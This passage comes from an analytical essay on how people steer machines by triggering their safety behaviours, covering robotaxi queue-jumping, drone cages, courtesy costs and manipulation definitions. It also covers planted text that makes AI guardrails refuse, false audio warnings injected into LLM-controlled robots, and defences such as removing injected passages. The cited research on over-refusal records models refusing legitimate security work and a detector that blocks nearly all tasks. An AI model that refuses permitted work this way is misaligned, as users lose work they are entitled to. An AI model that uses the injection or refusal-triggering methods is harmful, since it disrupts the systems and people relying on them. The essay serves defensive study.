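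The target's loss is easier to observe, but its size doesn't show whether the target had a right to what was lost. When the hijacked drone can no longer go where it is commanded, the hijacker loses a lot but had no right to command it. Small losses can also be misleading because they accumulate. Riley Rojas delays each Waymo she cuts off by only a few seconds, but a robot that everyone treats this way may hardly move. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about apps that keep people scrolling. Missing one chance to do the laundry is trivial, but the lost time can add up to years.

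Whether a trigger is feigned does not reliably show whether the steerer is hostile. Hostile steerers can use real triggers, as the thief's robot really is in the way, and so is the car of the driver who stages a crash. A fire drill is a false alarm that a building's owner arranges for everyone's benefit. The blogger's string is also feigned, in the sense that the blog contained nothing Claude's safeguards are meant to stop.

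Asking whether the target's owner consents works well for the drone, which belongs to the fleet that is caging it, but not when the target is an intruder. Tracebit's decoys stop AI agents that have broken into a company's network, and no attacker would consent to that. A use can also be harmful even if the owner consents, since a fleet operator could use a cage to hold its own drone above a neighbour's garden.

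Sometimes the authority comes from someone other than the owner. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a proposed US law under which officials could issue "geofence notices" during an emergency. A notice could require self-driving cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have to comply within two minutes. These notices would make claims of authority easier to check. If someone boxed in a robotaxi and claimed to be acting for the fire department, the lack of a notice would be a reason to doubt them.

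Harm to third parties counts against the staged crash and also against the blogger, whose readers could no longer ask Claude to summarise a post, but not against the thief. Even benign uses may also cause a slower kind of harm. Devon & Somerset Fire and Rescue Service warns in *Preventing false alarms in businesses* that people in buildings with frequent unwanted alarms may respond late, or not at all, to a real emergency. The makers of a machine might likewise weaken a safety behaviour that people keep setting off. Waymo's cars have become more assertive, although nobody has shown that queue-jumpers were the reason.

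Openness is the most useful criterion after purpose. The drones that form a cage could broadcast their positions, because their formation allows for the worst command the hijacker can give. The malware authors depended on nobody noticing what their text was for. But openness is an imperfect test, because some steerers expect approval for tactics that others object to. Both Rojas and the activists publicised theirs.

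Some defensible tactics also need secrecy. A decoy is of little use if the intruder knows which password is fake. But Tracebit can say publicly that it uses decoys, and has even published its texts. So it seems fairer to ask whether the steerer could admit to the practice in general than whether they could announce each use in advance.

### How much does a manoeuvre cost the other driver?

The cost criterion at least allows measurement, and the courtesy term that Dragan and co-authors proposed for self-driving cars is an attempt at it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, the paper that introduced the term, define it as

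courtesy cost = other driver's cost with the car's manoeuvre − that driver's best cost in a stated alternative.

A negative result counts as zero, so the car gets no credit for leaving a driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people mind losses more than they value gains. The planner multiplies the courtesy cost by a weight and adds it to the car's own costs.

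They consider three alternatives, in which the car isn't on the road, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as it was, for example at a constant speed.

Suppose a driver wants to turn right onto a road while a self-driving car approaches from the left. The driver could turn at once if the road were clear, but has to wait 4 seconds if the car keeps its speed. Counting only delay, the car's courtesy cost for keeping its speed is 4 seconds.

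| Alternative | Driver's shortest delay in the alternative | Courtesy cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car is absent | 0 seconds | 4 seconds |
| The car does all it can to help | 0 seconds | 4 seconds |
| The car carries on as before | 4 seconds | 0 seconds |

The car does the same thing in each row, but the driver loses 4 seconds by the first two standards and none by the last.

The choice of standard also changes what the car does next. Suppose that letting the driver go first would delay the car by 3 seconds, and that the planner gives both delays equal weight. By the first two standards, going first counts as delaying the driver by 4 seconds, so the car yields. By the last, it counts as no delay, so the car goes first. When Sun and colleagues simulated a right turn, the car likewise slowed down for the driver under the first two standards and went first under the last.

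In the simulated lane changes, the alternatives all produced the same result, because the other driver's best outcome was always to continue undisturbed. A car with a higher courtesy weight left a larger gap when it merged, or waited and merged behind the other driver. So the measure can rank merges by how much they inconvenience the other driver, at least where people agree on what that driver would otherwise have had.

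A steerer could exploit the standard in which the car carries on as before, because the comparison starts afresh at every step. A car that pushes in gradually would be counted as causing only slight inconvenience each time. Human conduct might be better judged against what would have happened if everyone had followed the rules of the road. The car going straight would then usually owe the turning driver nothing, while Rojas would owe something to a Waymo that reached the stop sign first. Sun and colleagues did not try this standard.

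The measure also leaves out people the planner isn't set up to consider. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so the car had to use an oncoming human driver's lane to get past. With a high courtesy weight, it first backed up to stop the vehicle behind it from getting in the human driver's way. The planner didn't count the blocked vehicle's delay, because the courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver. Sun and colleagues concede that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

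There is some evidence that ordinary drivers also take other people's delays into account. Sun and colleagues fitted two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 recorded lane changes on a California freeway, then tested both on another 53. The function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to those the drivers had taken. The fitted weight isn't necessarily right for a self-driving car, and they describe the choice of weight as an open problem.

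### Is setting off a reflex manipulation?

The problem of choosing an alternative also appears in research on manipulation by AI systems. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how to tell whether a recommender system, which picks the posts or videos a person sees, has harmed its user. Comparing the user with their earlier self doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better. Comparing them with a user who had no recommender leaves open what that user would have seen instead, which could be random posts, the newest posts or a competitor's choices.

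Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation along four axes. A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. It has *intent* if it behaves as though it were reasoning or planning to achieve that influence. *Covertness* is how unaware the person is of the attempt, and *harm* is the damage done. They don't combine these into a single definition because each axis raises problems. For example, a definition without intent would include a system that did harm once by accident, but there is no agreed way to measure intent.

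They do distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A driver who has to brake for a car cutting in can see what is happening and has only one acceptable choice, which fits coercion better than manipulation. A car that edges over to test whether a driver is attentive comes closer to manipulation, because the driver sees the movement but doesn't know its purpose.

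These distinctions fit less well when the target is a machine. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines manipulation as shaping another person's beliefs, emotions or decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. A robot that adds up pushes from nearby obstacles makes no judgement that a steerer could bypass. Carroll and colleagues come closest with "strategic manipulation", but they mention it only to distinguish it from their own subject. Machine-learning researchers use the term for people who adapt to a deployed system to get the result they want, as Rojas does at the stop sign.

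Triggering a machine's reflex can still be a way to manipulate a person. A seller who plants a health warning to steer a shopping agent has an incentive and a plan, and the shopper doesn't know about either. If the shopper ends up with a worse product, the case counts as manipulation of the shopper on all four axes, whether or not one thinks the agent was manipulated too.

Deception has a more exact definition, which does apply to machines. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use one that Ward developed with other colleagues. One agent deceives another about a statement if

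- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other falsely believes the statement, and
- it does not believe the statement itself.

Here, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.

Their example is a game about bluffing. A player, who is strong nine times out of ten, chooses to defend or retreat. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player, but sees only the player's move. The player gets 2 points for not being attacked. A strong player also gets 1 point for defending, and a weak player gets 1 for retreating. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a weak player gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends and deceives the opponent. The opponent has no reason to change its rule, because not attacking a player who defends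 is right 90% of the time. Many safety behaviours are open to bluffs for the same reason.

By this definition, a false position signal deceives a drone that swerves to avoid a neighbour that isn't there. But the victim of a robot that poses as an obstacle correctly detects an object in its way. It is wrong only if it takes the object for an ordinary obstacle, and it would have turned away even if it had known the object wasn't one. It therefore has no belief about the object's motives, and the thief hasn't deceived it.

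The definition gives a similar result for the Shai-Hulud file, where a guardrail cut models off after they had identified the planted text. If the guardrail would have blocked the file even after recognising the text as a decoy, the text did not deceive the guardrail. A system with a cruder safety behaviour is harder to deceive in this sense, and may be easier to steer. An unannounced fire drill is benign but deceives everyone in the building, so deception is a poor guide to whether a use is benign.

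The test for intention is more helpful with the two drivers. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have been willing to act differently had the effect been certain to happen anyway. The driver who stages a crash would not bother to cut in if the collision were going to happen anyway. The merging driver would still merge if the car behind were already slowing down, so the braking is a side effect. But the test doesn't distinguish the drone cage from the robot trap, or one use of text from the other, because all of them are intentional.

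Other writers have questioned whether covertness and intent are necessary. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points to guilt trips, which can work even when the victim recognises them. The researcher who pressured the agent Ash into leaving a chat server did so openly.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers an indifference criterion, under which a system can manipulate people unintentionally if it influences them with no regard for whether they reason well. This would cover a self-driving car that learned in training to rely on drivers braking, even if nobody planned it. The paper warns that the criterion might classify all generative AI as manipulative, and so fail to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests looking instead at the intentions of designers or users, or at whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as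 in negligence.

Two surveys, both titled *AI Deception*, also define deception without referring to a machine's mind. *AI Deception* (2023) looks for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs in users. *AI Deception* (2025) draws on studies of animal signals and adds that the deceiver must benefit. Both definitions still require a false belief, so neither would cover a steerer who uses a real obstacle.

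Triggering a machine's reflex is therefore not manipulation in the usual sense. It is deception if the trigger is false and the machine's response depends on its being true. Calling an act manipulation or deception doesn't settle whether the steerer did anything wrong.

### False alarms and staged crashes in law

The law has long dealt with people who set off other people's safety behaviours. In England, knowingly giving the fire service a false alarm of fire is an offence, even if nobody gets hurt. Hereford & Worcester Fire and Rescue Service's *False Alarms* says the service doesn't want to discourage people who genuinely believe there is a fire. When faulty alarm systems repeatedly cause unwanted alarms, Devon & Somerset's service can recover the cost from those responsible for the building without treating them as criminals.

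The US offence is narrower. The U.S. Code's *False information and hoaxes* (2010) covers anyone who intends to convey false or misleading information about certain serious crimes, in circumstances where others may reasonably believe it. It is unclear how this would apply to text aimed at a language model. A person who found a request for nuclear weapons advice in a program's comments would be very unlikely to mistake it for a real plot, even if it triggered a guardrail.

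Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S2508* (2019), known as Alice's Law, a driver who intentionally causes a collision to commit insurance fraud is guilty of a felony. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. Kaplan (2019) explained in *Senator Anna M. Kaplan Passes Legislation Criminalizing Staged Car Accidents, "Alice's Law"* that the fraud was already illegal, but the crash itself carried no criminal penalty.

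A driver does not commit this offence by making a robotaxi brake hard without touching it, or by ramming it for a reason other than insurance fraud, though other laws may well apply in both cases. A reliable safety behaviour can even prevent the offence from being completed by stopping the robotaxi in time.

Financial law comes closest to a general rule about feigned triggers. Carroll and colleagues explain that regulators generally treat market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of supply, demand or price. The United States requires proof of intent, but the United Kingdom does not. This difference matters for trading programs because their intent is hard to prove, and it would matter for the same reason if an AI agent learned to trigger another agent's refusals.

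In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published recommendations on self-driving cars. They counted standing in front of a car to obstruct it as interference, along with hacking it or painting over its sensors, and found that most forms of interference were already crimes. One offence in England and Wales covers people who interfere with vehicles or roads "intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause", if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person.

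That wording combines several of the six criteria. A court would have to weigh intention, authority, reasons and danger. The wording would probably excuse a police officer who blocks a robotaxi, and might not cover someone who delays one harmlessly. The commissions also found a gap in the law on delivery robots and recommended closing it. A group that lifted an automated pizza vehicle onto a bus shelter would apparently not have committed the offence of taking a vehicle in England and Wales, because that offence excluded vehicles that can be controlled only from outside.

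New offences could easily catch the wrong people. In an earlier consultation published by the Scottish Law Commission, several companies wanted to make it a crime to obstruct a self-driving car, and some suggested using the car's recordings as evidence. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, strongly opposed laws that would stop people crossing roads where they wish. A group of rights-of-way officials noted that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road. A car's recording would show that a person was in its way, but not necessarily whether they had anywhere else to walk.

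Whether misleading a machine counts as hacking it is also unclear. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined this question under the main US anti-hacking law. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *danger will robinson* (2018), they compare a company founder who alters a stop sign to mislead a driverless car with a shoplifter who wears make-up to defeat face recognition. The two cases look very similar under that law, even though the shoplifter has every right to wear make-up and the founder has no right to change the sign. A person who steps in front of a car sends it no false information, so the argument for calling this hacking would be weaker.

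Calo and colleagues also argue that makers of AI products have a duty to anticipate tricks, and that failing to do so is as irresponsible as having poor security in general. A maker could then share the blame even when the steerer is clearly in the wrong.

### From judging to detecting

A court can spend months on a case, with witnesses and access to people's messages, while a delivery robot has perhaps a second to decide. Of the six criteria, it can observe its own losses and sometimes check whether a trigger is real, for example by comparing two sensors. It can check authority only if there is a reliable way to prove it, such as a signed message from its operator. It can only guess at the steerer's purpose from their behaviour.

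Detection also runs into the problem that hostile triggers are probably rare. Suppose 1 trigger in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile triggers but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 triggers, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 4,995. The chance that a flagged trigger is hostile is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = about 1.9%.

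A robot that treated every flag as an attack would be wrong about 98% of the time. Catching the 5% of hostile triggers that go undetected would barely help, because still only about 2% of flags would be correct. For half of flags to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on where the detector is used. If 1 trigger in 20 were hostile, half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Weapons text in the installation script of an unknown software package is more suspicious than the same text in a news article, partly because a larger share of triggers in such scripts are hostile. There are also few innocent reasons for it to be there, so a detector that looks for this combination could have a very low rate of false alarms.

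Repeated observation helps because each flag from the same source multiplies the odds that the source is hostile by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The next table assumes that 1 source in 1,000 is hostile, that a hostile source is hostile every time, and that the detector's errors are independent.

| Encounters, all flagged | Chance that the source is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 26.5% |
| 3 | 87.3% |
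| 4 | 99.2% |

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If a robot wrongly flags a badly parked van on Monday, it will probably flag the same van on Tuesday. Suppose a harmless source that has caused one false alarm has a 50% chance of causing another. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and the chance that the source is hostile rises to about 3.5% instead of 26.5%. Seeing the source in different circumstances would be more informative. A parked van is unlikely to keep turning up on whichever side pushes the robot away from its destination.

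A steerer can also behave harmlessly some of the time. In the simple calculation, one encounter without a flag exactly cancels one with a flag, so a steerer who alternated would often look no more suspicious than a stranger. But a harmless source should cause a flag only once in 20 encounters, so a detector that allowed for such behaviour could still use the mixed record as evidence, though it would need more encounters to detect the steerer.

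All of this requires the target to recognise a source it has seen before. A fleet could pool what its robots have seen, though this would mean keeping records on many people who did nothing wrong. A shopping agent can keep a list of suspicious websites, but a seller can publish each planted warning at a new address, so the agent may never see a second warning from the same source.

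## How can a system stay safe without being easy to steer?

A safety behaviour lets someone steer a system when they can trigger it, the response is predictable, it takes priority over the task, trying takes little effort and no penalty follows. Removing any one of these conditions takes away much of that control. But people also depend on some of them for protection. A pedestrian who stumbles into the road needs the car to brake reliably, even if stopping delays its passenger.

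### Penalties for the steerer

A penalty makes exploiting the safety behaviour unprofitable without changing the behaviour itself, so the car still brakes for everyone. Cooper and colleagues tested this with their one-lane bridge game. People recruited online each played 20 rounds, driving towards a bridge while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other end. They earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, but a player could do what the researchers called bullying, which meant driving onto the bridge anyway and forcing the self-driving car to back off.

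In the control group of 18 people, the self-driving car always backed off. In the experimental group of 37, it also backed off, but in the next round it took the bridge first and crossed so slowly that the player could earn at most 2 cents. It then returned to normal if the player had respected the right of way.

The researchers call this a "Stackelberg punishment". If M(A) is the player's best reply to the car's policy A, the car chooses the A that

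maximises the car's reward, provided that the player's reward from M(A) ≤ the cap.

With a cap of 2 cents, the best policy is to block the player for 18 seconds and then finish crossing. With no cap, the car would do best by always taking the bridge first, and the harshest possible punishment would be to block the player forever.

About 15% of people in each group never bullied the car. All 16 people in the control group who bullied it once did so again, compared with 17 of 31 in the experimental group. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). In the control group, 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% in the experimental group. Most players thought the car drove fairly, whether it punished them (85%) or not (91%).

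Using a simplified game, the researchers calculated that going first gained a player about 2 cents and that the punishment then cost 8 to 10 cents. This penalty is several times what should deter someone who only wants the money, yet more than half of the punished players bullied the car again. Some may have needed a second round to connect the punishment with their bullying.

In the experimental group, the car honked while a player was forcing it back and throughout each punishing round, so the horn itself may have contributed to the result. Players' comments mostly mention the lost time and money, but Cooper and colleagues accept that another experiment would be needed to separate the horn's effect from the punishment's. They also found informally that players did not understand the car's behaviour without the horn.

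The online players could not get hurt, and they always met the same car again within seconds. A driver who cuts in on a real road is usually gone before the car can respond. A fleet would have to recognise that driver later, perhaps by number plate, and could punish the wrong person if someone else was driving.

A real car probably also should not punish anyone. Blocking a driver for 18 seconds delays the car's own passenger and everyone behind. It works only if the other driver stops for the slow car, so the car would be relying on that driver's caution just as the driver relied on the car's. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the method would fit with the safety rules of a production car. Reporting dangerous driving to the police would avoid these problems, but few people would report a driver who made them lose a second at a stop sign.

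Penalties may have even less effect on AI agents. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town whose inhabitants all ran on a Grok model and could steal, punch and set fire to buildings. Penalised agents carried on as before. In one of the four studies, the median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A system that blocked harmful actions before they took effect worked much better, and no crimes occurred in any run under its strict version.

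One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study, so the result may not hold for other agents. The researchers also designed the system they were testing. But they found a problem that would affect any scheme of penalties. When the organisation that kept the town's records filed false reports against innocent agents, all 55 were upheld. A penalty can therefore become another trigger, which a steerer who can make false reports could use against a rival.

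### Less deference

Waymo has made its cars give way less readily. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told Bindley in December 2025 that the company was trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would. Ludwick did not mention people exploiting the cars as a reason for the change.

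Some residents liked the change. One frequent passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck, and now finds them as agile as an Uber driver. Others were uneasy, including a man who said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it in a crosswalk. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. The law at the time did not let them ticket a car without a driver, and a Waymo employee promised over the car's speaker to look into it.

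In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins blames the new style for further incidents, including one in which a Waymo passed a red light and entered a police standoff. The timing alone does not show that the new style caused them. Waymos also made mistakes when they drove more timidly, and neither article compares how often mistakes happened before and after the change. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, but that figure does not separate the newer software from the older. Measuring the effect would require crash and near-miss rates for each version on similar streets.

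How much such a change reduces safety depends on which kind of caution the company cuts. Waiting at a stop sign when it is the car's turn protects hardly anyone, so the car can stop doing this at little risk. Braking for a vehicle that has already pulled out prevents a crash. If Waymo reduced only the unnecessary waiting, Riley Rojas could no longer count on going first while both cars are standing still. She would still get to go first by pulling out, because the only way to prevent that is to build a car that would hit her.

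### Judging the other agent

A robot could also treat its neighbours according to how they behave. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) applies this idea to the safety filter, in which a constant *a* sets how fast a robot may approach the edge of danger. Each robot raises *a* for neighbours it trusts, letting them come closer, and lowers it for neighbours it distrusts.

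The adjustment depends on a trust score between −1 and 1. The score combines the margin by which the neighbour's movement satisfies the safety rule with the direction of that movement. A neighbour that turns away from its own route to leave more room gets a higher score. If a neighbour's destination is unknown, the robot can initially assume that the neighbour is heading straight for it, and raise the score if this proves wrong.

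In a simulation, three robots crossed an area where a hostile robot chased one of them and two others drove straight through without avoiding other robots. With adjustable filters, all three reached their destinations and stayed close to their intended paths, but with a fixed filter they were forced off their paths and did not arrive. Parwana and colleagues assumed perfect measurements and no limit on how hard a robot can accelerate or brake, so the safety guarantee may not hold for real machines.

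The method is better suited to indifferent neighbours than to steerers. In the earlier example of a steerer approaching a stationary robot, the robot started to move at a gap of 2 metres when a was 1. If distrust lowers a to 0.5, the robot starts to move at 3 metres, so the steerer can push it from further away. This did not cause a problem in the simulation, because the starting value of 0.8 was so cautious that the filter initially relaxed even towards the hostile robot.

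Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues (2025), in *AVOCADO*, estimate how much of the work of avoiding a collision the other agent will do. If two agents are about to collide, the program calculates the smallest change in velocity that would prevent it. The robot then makes the share

(1 − c) × the required change,

where c is the other agent's estimated cooperation, from 0 to 1. If the required change is 0.4 metres per second, the robot contributes 0.2 when it expects an equal effort, and the full 0.4 when it expects none. It updates c continuously from what its sensors show of the other agent's movement.

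The researchers compared this program with four others in simulated crowds of 10 to 25, in which some agents ignored the robots. More robots reached their goals without colliding under this program than under any of the others. It also worked on real robots moving among people. But in head-on encounters, a robot crashed when it started with a strongly mistaken assumption about the other agent. A robot that expected cooperation from an agent that ignored it corrected its estimate too late, and a robot that expected no cooperation crashed into a cooperative agent. Starting from a neutral estimate avoided both crashes.

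Martinez-Baselga and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody is trying to force a collision or herd the robot. A steerer could exploit the estimate by ignoring the robot, which would lower c and make the robot do all the avoiding. Reversing the rule, so that the robot gives less room to people who push, would remove this incentive but endanger anyone who looks pushy by accident, such as a child who hasn't seen the robot. Since a robot can't reliably detect intent, it is safer for it to respond to suspected steering by changing its task than by giving people less room. It could, for example, take another route or call its operator.

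### Random responses

In theory, a car could discourage people from pushing in by sometimes failing to yield. In the game of chicken, if a person who pushes in gains 1 when the car yields and loses 1,000 when it doesn't, pushing in stops being worthwhile once the car yields less than 99.9% of the time. A car that can brake successfully 99.99% of the time would have to deliberately not yield in about 9 of every 10,000 encounters to reach that threshold.

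The refusals to brake would also harm people who were not trying to gain anything. If a million people stepped out by mistake, a car that always braked as well as it could would hit about 100 of them, and the unpredictable car would hit about 1,000. The threat would not deter these people, because they did not decide to step out. It would deter people who step out deliberately only if they knew about it, so the company would have to announce that it designed its cars to sometimes not brake. Soni and Fox could test an unpredictable vehicle on people only because it moved very slowly and an operator was ready to stop it.

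Randomness is much less dangerous when the worst outcome is a delay. A car could vary how long it waits before moving off, or a robot could choose randomly between two equally safe ways round an obstacle. For most values of the cap, Cooper and colleagues' method would make the car choose randomly between two policies, such as blocking the player and going first. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues add very small random errors to the measured velocity of a nearby agent so that two robots facing each other don't get stuck in symmetrical positions. None of this would stop a fast, persistent steerer, which can see which way the robot turned and reposition itself.

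Randomness can similarly weaken guardrails for language models. The random changes in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* could make a guardrail miss most unsafe requests.

### Stopping or retreating

A designer can also keep the response predictable but make it less useful to a steerer. A robot that retreats from obstacles lets the steerer choose its direction. In the earlier example, the steerer pushed its target 5 metres off course in ten steps. If the robot had stopped instead, it would have been ten steps late but still on course, so the steerer could not have led it into a trap.

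Slowing down can also help when nobody is hostile. In an example from Parwana and colleagues, one robot is about to cross another's path. A strict filter could make the second robot back away and end up far from its route. With a relaxed filter, the second robot slows down, lets the first pass and continues.

Stopping also has drawbacks. If a robot stops whenever its safety behaviour is triggered, anyone can hold it in place for as long as they like, and a stationary robot may suit a thief just as well. Stopping does not prevent a collision with something that keeps coming, and on a freeway it can cause one, as it did when a Waymo stopped on US 101. It would also make it harder to herd a system for good reasons. If a hijacked drone hovers whenever other drones come near, for example, a fleet operator could perhaps hold it in place but could not push it home.

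As a compromise, the robot could stop first and move only if the other agent keeps approaching. It would then go forwards or backwards along its planned route wherever possible. A steerer could hurry it or send it back, but could divert it only when a sideways move was the last way to avoid a crash. No published trials appear to have tested such a rule against a steerer.

### Checking where a warning comes from

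Robots that understand speech will stop when someone shouts a warning, and a loudspeaker can produce the same words. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested four models that interpret text and images. The models controlled a simulated household robot and received a transcript of what its microphone picked up. The researchers inserted short false warnings into this transcript and tried seven sets of instructions for handling them. The table averages the results over the four models, using the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also includes calling a person unnecessarily and acknowledging the warning instead of working.

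| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust what you hear | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious, but don't stop completely | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through a list of checks | 22% | 42% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 12% | 41% |
| Act only on several signals in a short time | 9% | 41% |

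The instructions prevented many of the stops, but the robot often wasted time in other ways. When told to treat audio as unreliable, the Qwen model stopped in only 10% of trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept replying that it would ignore the warning. Qwen also often stalled without any false warning, so the attack did not cause all of the disruption. The same instruction made the robots unsafe, because all four models' response rate to genuine hazard warnings fell below 7%.

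Telling the model to obey only registered voices hardly helped, because a transcript does not show whose voice it was. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend checking the speaker before the speech becomes text, and using safety systems that do not depend on the language model, though they tested neither measure. Their results suggest that independent evidence helps. Across all conditions, the robot stopped in about 2% of trials when the false report was of a spill, which the camera could contradict, and in 11% when it was of an overheating motor, which the model had no temperature reading to check.

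Requiring proof of identity also has a drawback, because the robot may ignore a stranger who warns it about a child behind it if the stranger's voice isn't registered. A robot could instead slow down and check its sensors after any warning, but stay stopped only if it confirms a hazard or an authorised person tells it to stop. Strangers could then delay the robot but no longer shut it down. However, it would respond less strongly to a true warning that its sensors could not confirm.

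### Keeping alarming text from stopping the work

An agent that sorts documents can't demand proof of identity from everyone who wrote one, but it can make clear to the model that a document is material to analyse. Cohen advises putting a suspicious file in a marked block and stating that nothing inside it is a request.

Capable models can often make this distinction. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised planted text, including text about weapons, as inert or as attempted manipulation in all seven tests, and continued its analysis. But it refused when a readable file contained functions that actually worked like malware. Marking the file may also have no effect on a separate guardrail, which Cohen describes as evaluating the whole input at once.

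Developers also can't solve the problem by deleting alarming words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 34.3% of legitimate requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. The meaning of a request predicted refusals well, while keywords predicted them barely better than chance.

Another approach is to remove the suspicious passage and let the agent continue with the rest. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to find instructions addressed to AI systems in the material an agent reads. The small model can't follow instructions, so it is harder to manipulate. The table compares its effect on a GPT-4o agent doing practical tasks, such as managing email, with the effect of a detector that blocks the agent whenever it suspects an attack.

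| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 47% | 35% |
| Block the agent | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Remove the passage | 77% | 64% | 3% |

The blocking detector stopped every attack, but it also stopped nearly all the agent's work, even when there was no attack. Removal was slightly less secure but kept the agent useful. However, these attacks were instructions, and a paragraph about weapons that contains no instructions would probably get past this filter. There appear to be no published tests of removal against text designed to cause refusals.

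Removing suspicious text can also give a steerer something new to exploit. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a filter that looks for sentences addressed to the agent. When it finds one, it replaces that sentence and the rest of the tool's result with a harmless placeholder. Someone who could plant such a sentence near the top of a page might hide the reviews or prices below it. Removing less text would reduce this risk but leave more of an attack in place. The agent should at least know that something is missing, so that it does not treat the remaining text as complete.

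### After a refusal

Some refusals will still occur, and how much harm they do depends largely on the software around the model. They are easy to overlook because a classifier's refusal is not returned as an error. Anthropic even lists a refused request in a batch as having succeeded.

A security scanner should never count such a result as clean. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, recommends marking the item "assessment incomplete" and checking it another way. ESET similarly advises that no single model should decide whether code is safe, and that a missing answer should lead to further checks. Following these rules takes time and money but does not make the system less safe.

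The second model to read the file should be of a different kind from the first, since text that makes one model refuse often works on closely related models. It only needs to report what the file contains. Without the power to act, it is less dangerous if the text misleads it, which matters when it has weaker safeguards than the first model.

If people do the second check, a steerer could try to overwhelm them. Suppose reviewers can handle 50 files a day and normally receive 10. Someone who submits 1,000 files with planted text would create a backlog of weeks, and tired reviewers might start approving files without reading them. With a separate queue for each sender, the backlog would mostly delay that sender's own files. Olejnik also recommends keeping items separate, so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch.

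Guardrails that a steerer can slow down need a limit on how long they spend on each item. *From Shield to Target* recommends such limits after finding that planted text made guardrails' analyses 13 to 63 times as long. The system also needs a rule for what to do when time runs out. Letting the item through would be unsafe, and stopping the agent would give the steerer what they wanted. Holding back only that item avoids both problems if the agent can do the rest of its work without it.

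A system can also go back a step in its answer and try again. *SafeSpec* (2026) proposes doing this when a safety score drops too low. The system prompts the model to reconsider the request's intent, generates several continuations and chooses the safest. A single false alarm then doesn't end the answer. But someone seeking dangerous material also gets more attempts, so the method depends on how well the score detects harmful continuations.

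Before continuing, the software should remove the text that caused the refusal from the conversation, so that it doesn't cause more refusals. It may also need to remove the old refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed up to 20 refusals in the history before giving models ordinary tasks. The share of these tasks that the models refused rose from 0% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0% to 0.8% for Qwen3-30B, so clearing the history helps some models much more than others.

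Clearing the conversation can also remove some protection. The same study notes that earlier refusals can make a model safer against harmful requests, although the effect is unstable. Someone whose dangerous request has just failed might therefore have a better chance after a reset. Developers can reduce this risk by removing only the passage that caused the problem, and by keeping a record outside the conversation that they can use to limit repeated attempts from the same source.

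That record should include the reason for the refusal, although Anthropic does not give one in every case. With the reason and the document's name, an operator can tell a false alarm from a real one and notice when many refusals come from one sender. The sender should not automatically receive these details, because they would help someone trying to steer the system learn which text triggers a refusal.
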